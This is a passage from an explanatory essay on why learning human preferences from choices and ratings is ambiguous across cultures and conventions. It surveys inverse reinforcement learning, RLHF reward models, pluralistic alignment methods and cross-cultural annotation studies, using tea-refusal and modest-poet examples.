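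Program length depends on the language, and one could invent a language in which the intended explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations have short programs. Given that assumption, they prove that the three simple pairs are near the minimum length and that the reversed pair is about as short as the original. They only conjecture that the intended explanation is longer, citing the complexity of human biases and the many failed attempts to write down a formula for human rationality.

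It is implausible that a guest who declines tea has no preferences, but the company's two explanations for the marks are both sensible. Simplicity doesn't help much in choosing between them either. Describing the two communities together takes either one set of tastes and an extra rule about modesty, or one way of marking and an extra set of tastes, and it isn't obvious which description is shorter.

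People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it, although the proof applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can't come from observed behaviour alone. A child in the polite village has one source of evidence that a traveller lacks, because she knows whether she wanted tea when she declined it.

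The shared assumptions may not extend to other communities. A 1984 study by Miller found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that any division of behaviour into wants and biases contains information about the culture of whoever made it. If an engineer relies on her own sense of what is reasonable to separate the poets' wants from their manners, she may therefore be using her own community's conventions.

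### Attention and defaults

Xing (2026) reaches a similar result in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* for the comparisons used in RLHF. Annotators have limited time and attention, so they may split evenly between two answers either because the answers are equally good or because one contains a serious error that few of them notice. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

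Xing's model separates three influences on a comparison:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (true reward of A − true reward of B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing A and the probability of choosing B. The true reward is how the person would judge each answer after considering everything relevant. Attention is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that judgement affects the choice. The default is a push towards one answer regardless of its merits, and Xing gives the order and format of the answers as possible causes. A local convention, such as a habit of marking down praise of one's own work, would also be part of the default, though this reading is our own extension of the model.

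Xing's Proposition 3 shows that comparisons can't separate these influences. For any rewards and any levels of attention, one can choose defaults that reproduce the observed probabilities exactly. Each default is simply whatever remains after subtracting attention times the reward gap from the log-odds. A win rate of 20 per cent for praise corresponds to log-odds of −1.39, and all of these explanations produce it:

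| Explanation | Reward of praise minus reward of faults | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes praise | −1.39 | 1 | 0 |
| Strongly dislikes praise but is only half attentive | −2.77 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Doesn't care and follows a convention | 0 | 1 | −1.39 |
| Likes praise but follows a strong convention | 1.39 | 1 | −2.77 |

If the company could rule out defaults, it would know which reply these people preferred, because attention can't be negative. It still couldn't tell how much they preferred it, since a large difference that people barely notice can produce the same choices as a small one they see clearly. If defaults are possible, the company can't even be sure which reply they preferred.

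Xing shows that a convention need not make the model fit badly. If the convention adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each reply, the fitted reward is the true reward plus or minus that amount, and Bradley–Terry fits perfectly. The company therefore cannot tell from the fit how much of the reward came from the convention.

A bad fit can show that a model of people's choices is wrong without showing why. Xing tested whether any single set of scores could explain 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. If one set of scores explains the votes, adding the log-odds around any loop of comparisons (A over B, B over C, C over A) should give zero, apart from chance. Loops that didn't cancel made up 4.2 per cent of the variation, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations with chance alone, a difference that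 is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.008). But the misfit was small, and Xing notes that pooling different voters and questions could have caused it as easily as limited attention.

In one of the paper's examples, the best of three answers beats each of the others about 60 per cent of the time, while the second-best beats the worst 88 per cent of the time because that difference is easier to see. Bradley–Terry then ranks the second-best answer first. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which three types of people have different tastes, with nearly the same win rates and the same kind of reversal. A developer with only those win rates couldn't tell whether people disagreed or had overlooked something.

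Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but their response times were informative, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This task tested eyesight rather than preference. Response times may be hard to interpret where conventions are involved, since a guest may quickly refuse tea because she dislikes it or because politeness has made refusing automatic.

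### How far a small error can spread

A developer could accept that the choice model will never be exactly right and hope that a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. Their results assume unlimited data, so they apply to errors that more observations would not remove.

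A learner using the Boltzmann model can assume the wrong value of the rationality parameter β and still rank every course of action correctly, as long as the true and assumed values are both positive. This is the only error in the model that leaves the whole ranking correct. If the learner only needs to find the best course of action, the person can depart from the model in many ways, provided that in every situation she is most likely to do what is best for her. Someone who marks replies in reverse fails even this weaker condition, because she is least likely to mark the reply she likes best. A learner that takes her marks as approval will therefore rank the replies incorrectly.

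In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that small errors about the environment are not guaranteed to do little damage, although in 2023 they had thought the damage would presumably be small. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all courses of action identically, to 1. They prove that for the Boltzmann model, and for any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can move the inferred reward function by a distance of almost 1.

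If someone's reward for tea is 0.004 higher than for water, she is nearly indifferent and chooses tea 50.1 per cent of the time when β is 1. If it is 0.004 lower, she chooses tea 49.9 per cent of the time. A distortion of a fifth of a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse her apparent preference. This is less serious than it sounds, because the scale doesn't measure the strength of a preference, so reversing a faint one counts as a total error. Still, a preference that looks faint in the data may be strong, as when people overlook a serious error in an answer.

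Skalse and Abate also prove that the learner can be off by at least 0.5, which they consider very large, if it is even slightly wrong about what tends to happen after each action or about how much people discount later rewards. Suppose an observer in the polite village believes that a second offer follows a refusal half the time, when it actually does so 51 per cent of the time. He could explain a refusal with a reward of 0 for refusing, or with a reward of +100 if a second offer comes and −100 if it doesn't, since he expects these to average to 0. At the true rate, refusing is worth +2 under the second explanation and still 0 under the first.

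These are worst cases, and this one depends on an implausible reward function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one is still among them. They do not estimate how large the errors would typically be with real people. But their results show that a developer can't assume a nearly correct account of local manners is good enough.

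### What would break the tie

All the proposed solutions add an assumption, and some of those assumptions are much more useful than others when conventions differ.

One approach is to model known biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. The model has to include the right bias, so for the poets, someone would have to know about modesty and add it.

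Others, including Shah and colleagues in 2019, have tried to learn the biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe such work as relying on two assumptions. The first is that people are close to the Boltzmann model, so the program can start there and adjust. That may work for forgetful people, but a plain reading of the poets' marks already fits them perfectly, so a program that starts from that reading has no reason to adjust. The second is that the program can first practise on people whose rewards it knows. This could work for the poets, provided the practice examples come from people with the same manners.

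Economists have studied the same problem for decades. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare economists' methods with those of machine learning and count the unknowns in a model of someone who makes a series of decisions. These unknowns include her rewards, her beliefs about what each action leads to and how much she discounts the future. By their formula, a problem with ten situations and two possible actions has 211 unknowns, but her behaviour supplies only ten probabilities from which to infer them.

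Economists often fill part of this gap by fixing the reward of one action in every situation. Lee and colleagues, who studied people reading novels in instalments, set the reward for stopping at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Suppose an economist sets the reward for refusing tea at zero in both villages. If people in the polite village get a reward of 1.5 from refusing politely and would get 1 from the tea, the model will estimate their reward from tea as −0.5.

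Another common assumption, called rational expectations, is that people's beliefs match what happens. It helps more in the tea example. An observer with records of whole visits could count how often a second offer follows a refusal, assume that guests expect it, and conclude that they lose little by refusing. The observer would then have learned part of the convention from the hosts' behaviour. But repeating an offer is also a choice, and the observer has to assume that hosts do it because they know what a first refusal means and not because they like to insist.

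Economists can also do the reverse and infer beliefs from choices when the rewards are known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some further assumptions about the form of the beliefs, they could infer from the serves how players thought each serve direction would affect their chances of winning. Similarly, if a host knows that his guest wants tea, her refusal suggests that she expects him to ask again. Usually, though, the host is trying to find out what she wants.

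Observing people in several environments can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that a learner can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by observing it in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. The proof assumes that the rewards stay the same and that the learner knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. This method doesn't help with poets who mark in reverse, because the two minus signs cancel in every environment. A new environment helps only if the convention lapses there, as it does at the third offer, and the learner knows this.

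The learner could also assume that different people have something in common. Yao and colleagues showed that a learner can identify both rewards and discounting from experts who look different distances ahead, if the experts share one reward function. The company would attribute every difference in the two communities' marks to manners if it assumed that they share one reward function, and to taste if it assumed that they share one way of marking. Either way, it would be assuming the answer to the question it wanted to investigate.

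A weaker version of this assumption, that one person's tastes stay the same as she moves between communities, may be more realistic. Suppose someone often travels between the two tea villages and follows local custom in each. If she refuses the first offer more often in one of them, and her taste for tea doesn't change, the difference reflects the custom. The observer must recognise her in both villages and assume that she isn't, for instance, less thirsty in one of them. That assumption is easier to check than one about everybody's tastes.

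### How language models resolved an ambiguous record

When the evidence doesn't decide between two explanations, a system that has to answer falls back on its own assumptions. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models do in such a case. The experiment involves telling values from surface features rather than comparing communities, but its structure is similar. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of them happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that knows only her past choices can't tell whether she wants explanations or family doctors.

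Each test began with 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. For example, the user might always choose an AI system that avoided harm and wrote formally over one that was fair and wrote informally. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose a system that avoided harm and wrote informally or one that was fair and wrote formally. Predicting the first counted as following the value, and predicting the second counted as following the surface feature. The tests covered eleven values, including honesty-like duties and respect for tradition, and twenty surface features that people had rated as shallow.

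Across 104,725 answers, the nine models followed the value 30 per cent of the time. Individual models scored between 23 and 40 per cent, all below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones on average. The newest models dated from April 2025, so the scores may not apply to current systems.

The number of examples made almost no difference, with averages of 31 per cent after 5 choices and 30 per cent after 20 or 40. This is to be expected because each new choice fitted both explanations as well as the one before.

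A low score doesn't necessarily mean the models were wrong, because the record was equally consistent with a user who cared about formal writing. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable and that real preferences are rarely so perfectly entangled. When they checked the scenarios with people, participants predicted the value-based choice 91 per cent of the time. But those participants knew which value the user preferred, so their answers don't show how people would handle the ambiguous version.

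Misunderstanding the task doesn't fully explain the models' poor results. When the researchers told them to go by the underlying value, the average rose only to 33 per cent. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features. Yet the models were highly accurate on the scenario checks, where the researchers told them which values the options represented. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the models could apply a value they were given but struggled to infer one from the choices.

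## Is it enough to learn a separate reward for each community?

A company that knows which community each annotator belongs to can fit a separate reward function to each community's comparisons instead of pooling them. In the poem experiment, this gives everyone the replies they want if the smaller community dislikes praise.

If people in the smaller community like praise and mark it as worse only out of modesty, pooling serves them better than a separate reward. A chatbot trained hard on the pooled comparisons praised 92 per cent of poems, because pooling mixed the smaller community's marks with those of people who like praise and mark it as better. The chatbot would praise about one poem in a million if it were trained equally hard on the smaller community's own reward function, in which praise scores 1.39 below the list of faults.

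The separate reward function would still predict their marks very well, but only because it represents the difference in meaning as a difference in taste. It may therefore fail to predict what these people do when the convention doesn't apply.

### Four countries and one bargaining game

Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2012), in *A Cultural Decision-Making Model for Negotiation based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned separate rewards for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. They wanted to know why players in different countries behave differently. People might want different things, or they might want the same things everywhere but face different conventions, as drivers in England and America both want to arrive safely but keep to different sides of the road.

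The researchers worked from the rates of offers and refusals that Roth and colleagues published in 1991 for the United States, Japan, Israel and the former Yugoslavia. They used these rates to build simulated players for each country, who played five rounds against each other for $100. The published rates covered only the first and last rounds, so the researchers interpolated the three in between.

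The reward function was a weighted sum of yes-or-no features:

R(s, a) = Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(s, a)

Here s is the state of the game and a is the player's action. Each feature φᵢ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is its weight. The features covered the player's own gain, the other player's gain, the ratio between them, the smaller of the two gains, and each side's winnings so far. The researchers paired each feature with every possible action, so one of the resulting features is "I offered 40 and gained at least 60".

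To find the weights, the program began with random behaviour and compared the resulting games with those of the simulated country. It adjusted the weights, learned the best way to play under them, and repeated this until the two sets of games were close. Nouri and colleagues compared the result with two baselines, one with random weights and one that rewarded only the player's own money.

They scored each model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the country's figures, Σ P(i) · log₂(P(i)/Q(i)), averaged over both directions. The score is 0 when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. If people accept an offer 80 per cent of the time and a model accepts it 63 per cent, the score is about 0.1.

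| Players | Random weights | Money only | Own country's weights | Other countries' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposers | 3.95 | 19.82 | 2.84 | 7.32 to 14.13 |
| Japanese proposers | 4.01 | 4.86 | 0.74 | 4.89 to 14.25 |
| Israeli proposers | 3.68 | 16.11 | 1.29 | 3.92 to 19.52 |
| Yugoslav proposers | 9.28 | 3.49 | 1.73 | 3.32 to 19.84 |
| US responders | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.08 to 19.10 |
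| Japanese responders | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 to 15.25 |
| Israeli responders | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 6.95 to 13.08 |
| Yugoslav responders | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.12 to 8.16 |

The learned weights beat both baselines in every row. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the program used one country's weights while learning to play against another country's simulated players. There, a country's own weights did best in six cases and tied with Israel's in the other two. Nouri and colleagues conclude that cultures differ in their goals as well as their conventions.

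The money-only baseline is a weak test of that conclusion. It shows that players don't all care about money alone, which students had already shown by refusing low offers. Players everywhere might still share a richer goal, such as money plus a good reputation, and pursue it under different conventions. The researchers also treated a convention as an expectation about how the other player will behave. None of their features could represent a large offer creating a debt in one place but not in another. If offers did differ in this way, the difference would have to show up in the weights on offers and gains.

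The last column also counts against reading the weights as values. By my count of the published figures, 19 of the 24 borrowed sets of weights did worse than random ones. It is hard to believe that what Japanese players want is a worse guide to American players' choices than random weights are.

More likely, the weights fitted one set of opponents and little else. With 33 features of the gains and 11 possible offers, a proposer's reward function has at least 363 weights, and the program fitted them to a few published percentages. One feature is "I offered 40 and gained at least 0", which is true whenever the player offers 40, so its weight rewards that offer whatever the gain. A reward function with such features can come close to the empty solution that Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which a person wants to do whatever she does.

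Nouri and colleagues also compared each finished model with every country's figures, without retraining. They report that the model trained on a country's own data was usually the best match, but in the published numbers this is true in only three of eight cases. The Japanese model matched American proposers best and the American model matched them worst. For responders, the American model was the closest match for all four countries. The researchers acknowledge several of these exceptions and suggest that the program may not have settled on its final weights, or that it needed more features.

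### Giving away onions

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used data from real people. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks work in adjoining kitchens and score points for each onion soup they deliver in 60 seconds. The cook on the right has to walk much further for onions. The cook on the left can put an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this takes time she could spend on her own soup.

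Participants played the first round on the left. They didn't know that the cook on the right was a program, which called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. Latino participants gave 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants gave 0.14.

The researchers cut the first-round records into 2,958 short sequences, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when she put it down. In 476 of them, she left it on the bridge. They used maximum-entropy IRL to train one AI agent on each group's sequences. A small neural network computed the reward from 18 numbers describing the game, including the player's position and direction, whether there were onions in the pot or on the bridge, and whether each player was holding one. For comparison, they trained a third agent on the sequences that ended at the bridge and a fourth on those that ended at the player's own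 pot.

Both groups' reward functions assigned a high value to onions in the player's own pot. The Latino agent's reward function also assigned more value than the White agent's to an onion on the bridge or in the other player's hands. On a scale where having the onions oneself is worth 1, the other player having one was worth 0.27 to the Latino agent and 0.08 to the White agent. The figures for the other two agents were 1 and 0.

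To test whether the rewards would carry over to new layouts, Oliveira and colleagues created six new kitchens by moving the players, counters and onions. Giving took fewer steps than cooking in three kitchens, more in two, and about the same number in one. They divided the average reward along a path that ended in giving by the average reward along a path that ended in cooking. The Latino agent had the higher ratio in every kitchen.

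The researchers also designed a task without onions. An agent receives a salary at intervals, pays unpredictable expenses, and decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to another agent with a much smaller salary. They matched "the other player has an onion" to "the other player has money" by hand and kept the values of 0.27 and 0.08. The Latino agent donated more often.

### What an onion on the bridge could mean

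Oliveira and colleagues interpret the giving as altruism, meaning behaviour that benefits someone else but leaves the giver worse off. This is a fair description of the act, but players could have had many reasons for giving, and these reasons lead to different behaviour in other situations.

| Why a player might give an onion | If the other cook stopped asking | In the money task |
|---|---|---|
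| She wants the other cook to do well | Still gives | Gives |
| She thinks the kitchens are unfair | Still gives | Gives, because the salaries are unequal too |
| She finds it rude to ignore a request | Stops | Keeps her money, because nobody asks |
| She hopes for a favour in return | Gives if she still expects one | Keeps her money, because the other agent can't repay her |
| She takes the game for a team effort | Still gives | Depends on whether she sees a team |
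| Her points are worth nothing, so giving is free | Still gives | Keeps her money if she has a use for it |

The transfer tests can't be used to distinguish these reasons, because no people took them. The researchers set one agent to place a higher value on the other player's onions, and it would have given more whatever the participants' reasons were. If Latino participants gave more only because they thought it rude to ignore a request, they might give no more than White participants in the money task, and the agent's behavior would not match theirs.

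The reward function could not have captured this courtesy anyway, because the call for help isn't among its 18 numbers. Imagine two communities that both give 24 onions per 100 soups. People in one enjoy helping, while people in the other would rather cook but feel they must answer a request. Because they behave the same way in the first round, they get the same reward function. When the other cook then stops asking for help, the first community keeps giving and the second stops, but the reward function predicts that both will continue. Learning a separate reward for each community wouldn't help, since the two rewards would be identical.

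The later rounds give some reason to doubt that the learned values are stable. In the second round, participants moved to the worse kitchen, and the program in the better one helped half of them and ignored the rest. In the third round, participants returned to the better kitchen. Those who had received help gave about twice as many onions per soup as in the first round, while the others gave about as many as before. If their taste for helping were fixed, their giving would not have doubled within a minute. They may have been returning a favour, or they may have learned from the other cook how to play this game. The difference between the Latino and White participants was also statistically significant only in the first round, the round the researchers used for training.

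Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured behaviour and not intentions, studied a single kind of generosity, and paid participants the same however many soups they delivered. They propose having people from both groups play the money game, and say that if the results don't match the agents' behaviour, the agents are "culturally misaligned". They also cite work by Cronk, who found that Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when he framed it in terms of a local custom of gift-giving. The men's culture was the same in both versions, so a single reward function for "Maasai men" would have mispredicted their choices in at least one version unless it accounted for the framing.

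The researchers defend the method by arguing that children learn values the same way, by watching the people around them. In the University of Washington's account of the study, co-author Andrew Meltzoff describes values as "more 'caught' than 'taught'", and senior author Rajesh Rao expects the method to scale with larger and more varied datasets from each culture. More varied data would help if it included settings where a custom does not hold. But children also hear adults explain why they should share, and the agents received no such explanations.

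An AI cook that only has to fit in with human partners in this same kitchen doesn't need such explanations, because it can give onions as often as they do without knowing why.

### Native speakers as judges

Developers of language models can do the same by collecting preferences from each community's own members. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, on topics such as food, proverbs, manners and everyday habits. Native speakers ranked nine language models' answers to each question and rated them from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each question and trained smaller models on the pairs, mostly by direct preference optimisation.

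They tested the models on 150 further questions per culture. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 against one written by a person, and its scores closely tracked those of native speakers. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained the most, rising from 3.78 to 4.88 on Chinese questions. Gemma 2, with 9 billion, rose from 5.33 to 5.84 on Arabic questions, while Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model barely improved on Chinese ones, from 3.53 to 3.61. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some knowledge of a culture before preferences can help it. These are small models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

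Training on local preferences usually helped more than training on general ones. In Chinese, Llama 3.1 scored 4.89 after training on local ratings and 4.16 after training on a translated set of general-purpose preferences. In Arabic, it scored slightly lower with the local ratings, at 3.87 compared with 3.88.

CARE avoids part of the problem with the onion game because it asked annotators to judge whether an answer suited their culture, which made them act as experts on local conventions. One question concerns *laowai*, a Chinese word for foreigners that models often describe as disrespectful, although it is usually neutral. A native speaker can correct that, and someone who knew taarof could mark down a reply in which a passenger accepts a free taxi ride. Such ratings can teach a model what a word or gesture means.

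Ratings of which reply suits a culture don't show what an annotator would like for herself, or whether the ratings themselves follow a convention. A modest poet asked which reply to her poem suits her culture might correctly choose the one that lists the poem's faults. She would still be disappointed if the company then sent her that reply in private.

### What a group label costs

Fitting one reward function to a group requires deciding who belongs to it and then treating its members alike. In the onion game, the Latino and White averages differed by 0.10 onions per soup, but the standard deviations within the groups were 0.28 and 0.21. Oliveira, Li and colleagues noted in an earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in giving. An assistant that used the "Latino"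 reward for every Latino user would therefore be guessing each person's preferences from an average that predicts individuals poorly.

The choice of label is also partly arbitrary. Men gave more onions than women, and the researchers report that this difference was twice as large as the one between the two cultural groups. They would have been at least as justified in using the same data to train one agent for men and another for women. Gender could also account for some of the raw difference between the cultural groups, because women made up 78 per cent of the White participants and 52 per cent of the Latino participants. However, the researchers report that Latino participants still gave significantly more after they controlled for gender.

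Stereotyping can enter through the data as well. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent that learns from a community may pick up that community's prejudices, and they suggest filters on what the agent learns and does. They also worry that someone could dishonestly win a person's trust by using an agent that imitates that person's culture.

Dividing people into communities leaves less data for each. In CARE, two native speakers supplied the main Arab ratings, two supplied the Chinese ratings and five supplied the Japanese ratings. When extra annotators rated a sample of the questions, they agreed closely with the first group. But Guo and colleagues had deliberately left out controversial topics, such as arguments about the niqab, because these bring out differing personal views. The agreement therefore doesn't show that two people can represent Arab views on questions where Arabs disagree.

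When researchers have no data, they may rely on a general description of a culture. In *Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters*, an extended version of their earlier study, Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2014) also set weights by hand for nine countries, using Geert Hofstede's ratings of national cultures on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The hand-made American player offered $41.88 on average, close to the real figure of $42.25. The Israeli one offered $21.66, about half of what Israelis actually offered. Nouri and colleagues say that setting weights this way involves fairly arbitrary decisions, and that individuals can differ quite a bit from their culture's norms. They prefer IRL because, they argue, it learns directly from the data without making assumptions. But researchers using IRL still have to choose the features, and Nouri and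 colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have missed something important for some cultures.

### Mixtures instead of groups

A newer family of methods does without group labels. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, object that predefined groups hide the differences among their members and that many people don't fit neatly into one. They describe each person as a mixture of a few reward functions that everybody shares:

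rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ · R₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂ · R₂(x, y) + … + wᵢB · RB(x, y)

Here x is a question, y is an answer, and R₁ to RB are the shared rewards. Person i has weights wᵢ₁ to wᵢB, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. The program fits the shared rewards and everyone's weights together, using the Bradley–Terry model. For a new person, it keeps the shared rewards fixed and fits only her weights, so it needs few comparisons from her. Researchers call this a low-rank model because a small number of shared rewards replaces a separate, complete reward function for each person.

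Suppose the poem experiment has two shared rewards. One favours warmth and scores praise 2 points above the list of faults, while the other favours candour and scores praise 2 points below the list. Someone with a weight of 0.85 on warmth and 0.15 on candour has a gap of 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 2 = 1.4 in favour of praise, which is about right for the larger community. Reversing the weights gives the same gap in favour of the list, which is about right for the smaller community. A member of the smaller community who marks praise as better gets her own weights, whatever her neighbours choose.

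Bose and colleagues report that on several datasets their method predicted the preferences of people it had not trained on better than earlier methods did. This largely answers the objection about stereotyping and much of the one about thin data, since everyone's comparisons help to fit the shared rewards. But the method doesn't account for differences in what a mark means. It still takes each mark as a sign of what the person wants, so it misreads individuals in the same way that a separate reward for each community misreads communities. For example, it gives both the modest poet and the poet who dislikes praise a weight of 0.15 on warmth.

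People who belong to several communities also pose a difficulty, because LoRe gives each person one set of weights for all occasions. If a woman travels between the two tea villages and follows the local custom in each, she will accept tea in one and refuse it in the other, and LoRe will infer that she likes tea only mildly. If the record of each offer included the village, a sufficiently flexible shared reward could predict her answers in both, but it would do so by scoring tea differently in the two places, even though her taste for tea is the same in both.

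*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) builds on LoRe to keep AI systems aligned with changing values. The system first learns a set of shared rewards and each person's weights, which combine the shared rewards into a personal reward function. Some of these personal reward functions then act as a jury, which ranks a language model's candidate answers and picks one by an explicit voting rule. Over time, developers collect a few comparisons from new people, fit weights for them on the original shared rewards, and add their reward functions to the jury. Freedman cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights.

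The jury has an advantage over pooling because anyone can inspect how each member voted and how the voting rule combined the votes. Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, using six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority, as the shared rewards. The fitted reward functions ranked pairs of answers the same way as the true ones 86 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the century. Four voting rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one of three questions when the jurors came from all three centuries.

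Freedman calls this a proof of concept and notes that psychologists have validated the six concerns across present-day populations but not across time. The simulated people also chose directly according to their true rewards, with some random error, so the 86 to 91 per cent result doesn't measure how well the method would work on people whose choices don't mean what they seem to mean.

Freedman also drops LoRe's rule against negative weights, so that one person can dislike what another likes. This makes sense for moral disagreements, but it gives the program another way to mistake a modest person's reversed marks for reversed tastes. Updating the jury over time carries the same risk. Suppose young people in the polite village drop the ritual and accept the first cup whenever they want one. The new jurors' weights would make it look as though the village had become fond of tea, when only its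 manners had changed.

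## Can differences in how people answer be measured and corrected?

A company that fits separate rewards or a mixture of rewards uses annotators' marks as given. It could instead try to correct the marks first. Survey researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because people in different places often understand the same question or use the same rating scale differently. A question has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in every group that answers it. Otherwise, a difference between two groups' answers may come from the question rather than from the people.

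In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers need to check what annotators' answers measure before deciding how to combine them. One of their examples is the word "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she has failed an exam. One reply explains how to retake it, and the other consoles her. Two annotators might both want consolation in her place, but disagree about which reply is more helpful because one takes "helpful" to mean informative.

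Ghafouri and colleagues say personalised rewards may be appropriate if annotators want different things. If annotators read the question differently, the developer should improve it, perhaps by asking separately how informative and how consoling each reply is. The modest poets are a third case, because they understand the question and follow a convention in answering it. A correction that works for one of these cases may fail for another.

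### What repeated ratings show

A simple check is whether people give the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two datasets that use scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a request to a chatbot is. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20 per cent), and in PluriHarms 240 of 673 were (36 per cent).

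In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, someone scored an identical exchange more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, or answers from people with no opinion to report. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They attributed four cases to confusion about the task and only one to a genuine but unsettled preference. These labels are less certain than the scores because they depend partly on the researchers' view of which exchanges anyone could have an opinion about.

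PluriHarms shows how much wording can matter. People's scores for two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

Discarding inconsistent annotators also changes the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests. But the consistent annotators aren't necessarily better judges. Someone who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could account for part of the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

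All of these figures measure how far people disagree with themselves, not how communities differ. In PluriHarms, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent. A poet who modestly marks down praise every time would pass a consistency check, and so would an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't reveal such differences, and recommend comparing how groups respond to particular questions or interviewing annotators about how they understood them.

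### Judges in twelve countries

*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) did compare groups. It recruited 60 annotators, five from each of twelve countries, to judge 31 short scenes each. They rated whether the AI in each scene showed an undesirable behaviour, such as political bias or going along with a user's delusions, fully, partly or not at all. The scenes tested eleven questions about where to draw the line. One was whether helping with a practical task counts as endorsing the belief behind it. In a scene written for the Philippines, an AI names medical causes for an illness but agrees to keep a log that mentions *usog*, a folk explanation for it.

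The most common answer was the same in every country for only one of the eleven questions, and for four questions the most common answers in different countries were direct opposites. In Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria, for example, most annotators said that an AI that invoked a stereotype was showing bias, while in the other countries most said it was only partly biased or not biased at all.

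These results suggest that one standard for judging AI behaviour won't suit everyone, but they don't show why. An AI model had adapted each scene to the annotators' country, so people in Egypt judged different text from people in Canada. Each country also had only five annotators, so one person could change a country's answer.

Many developers now use AI models as judges in place of annotators. Ayad and colleagues tested four of them on the same scenes, and the one they chose, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human majority 67.7 per cent of the time. The AI judges did best in countries where people agreed with one another, such as Nigeria, so some of their apparent errors may reflect disagreement within a country. The setting of a test also affected the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 8.8 out of 10 for political bias in scenarios that mentioned no culture but averaged 2.7 across scenarios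 set in the twelve countries. A developer who ran only the first kind would have reached the opposite conclusion about the model.

### Rating the same fictional people

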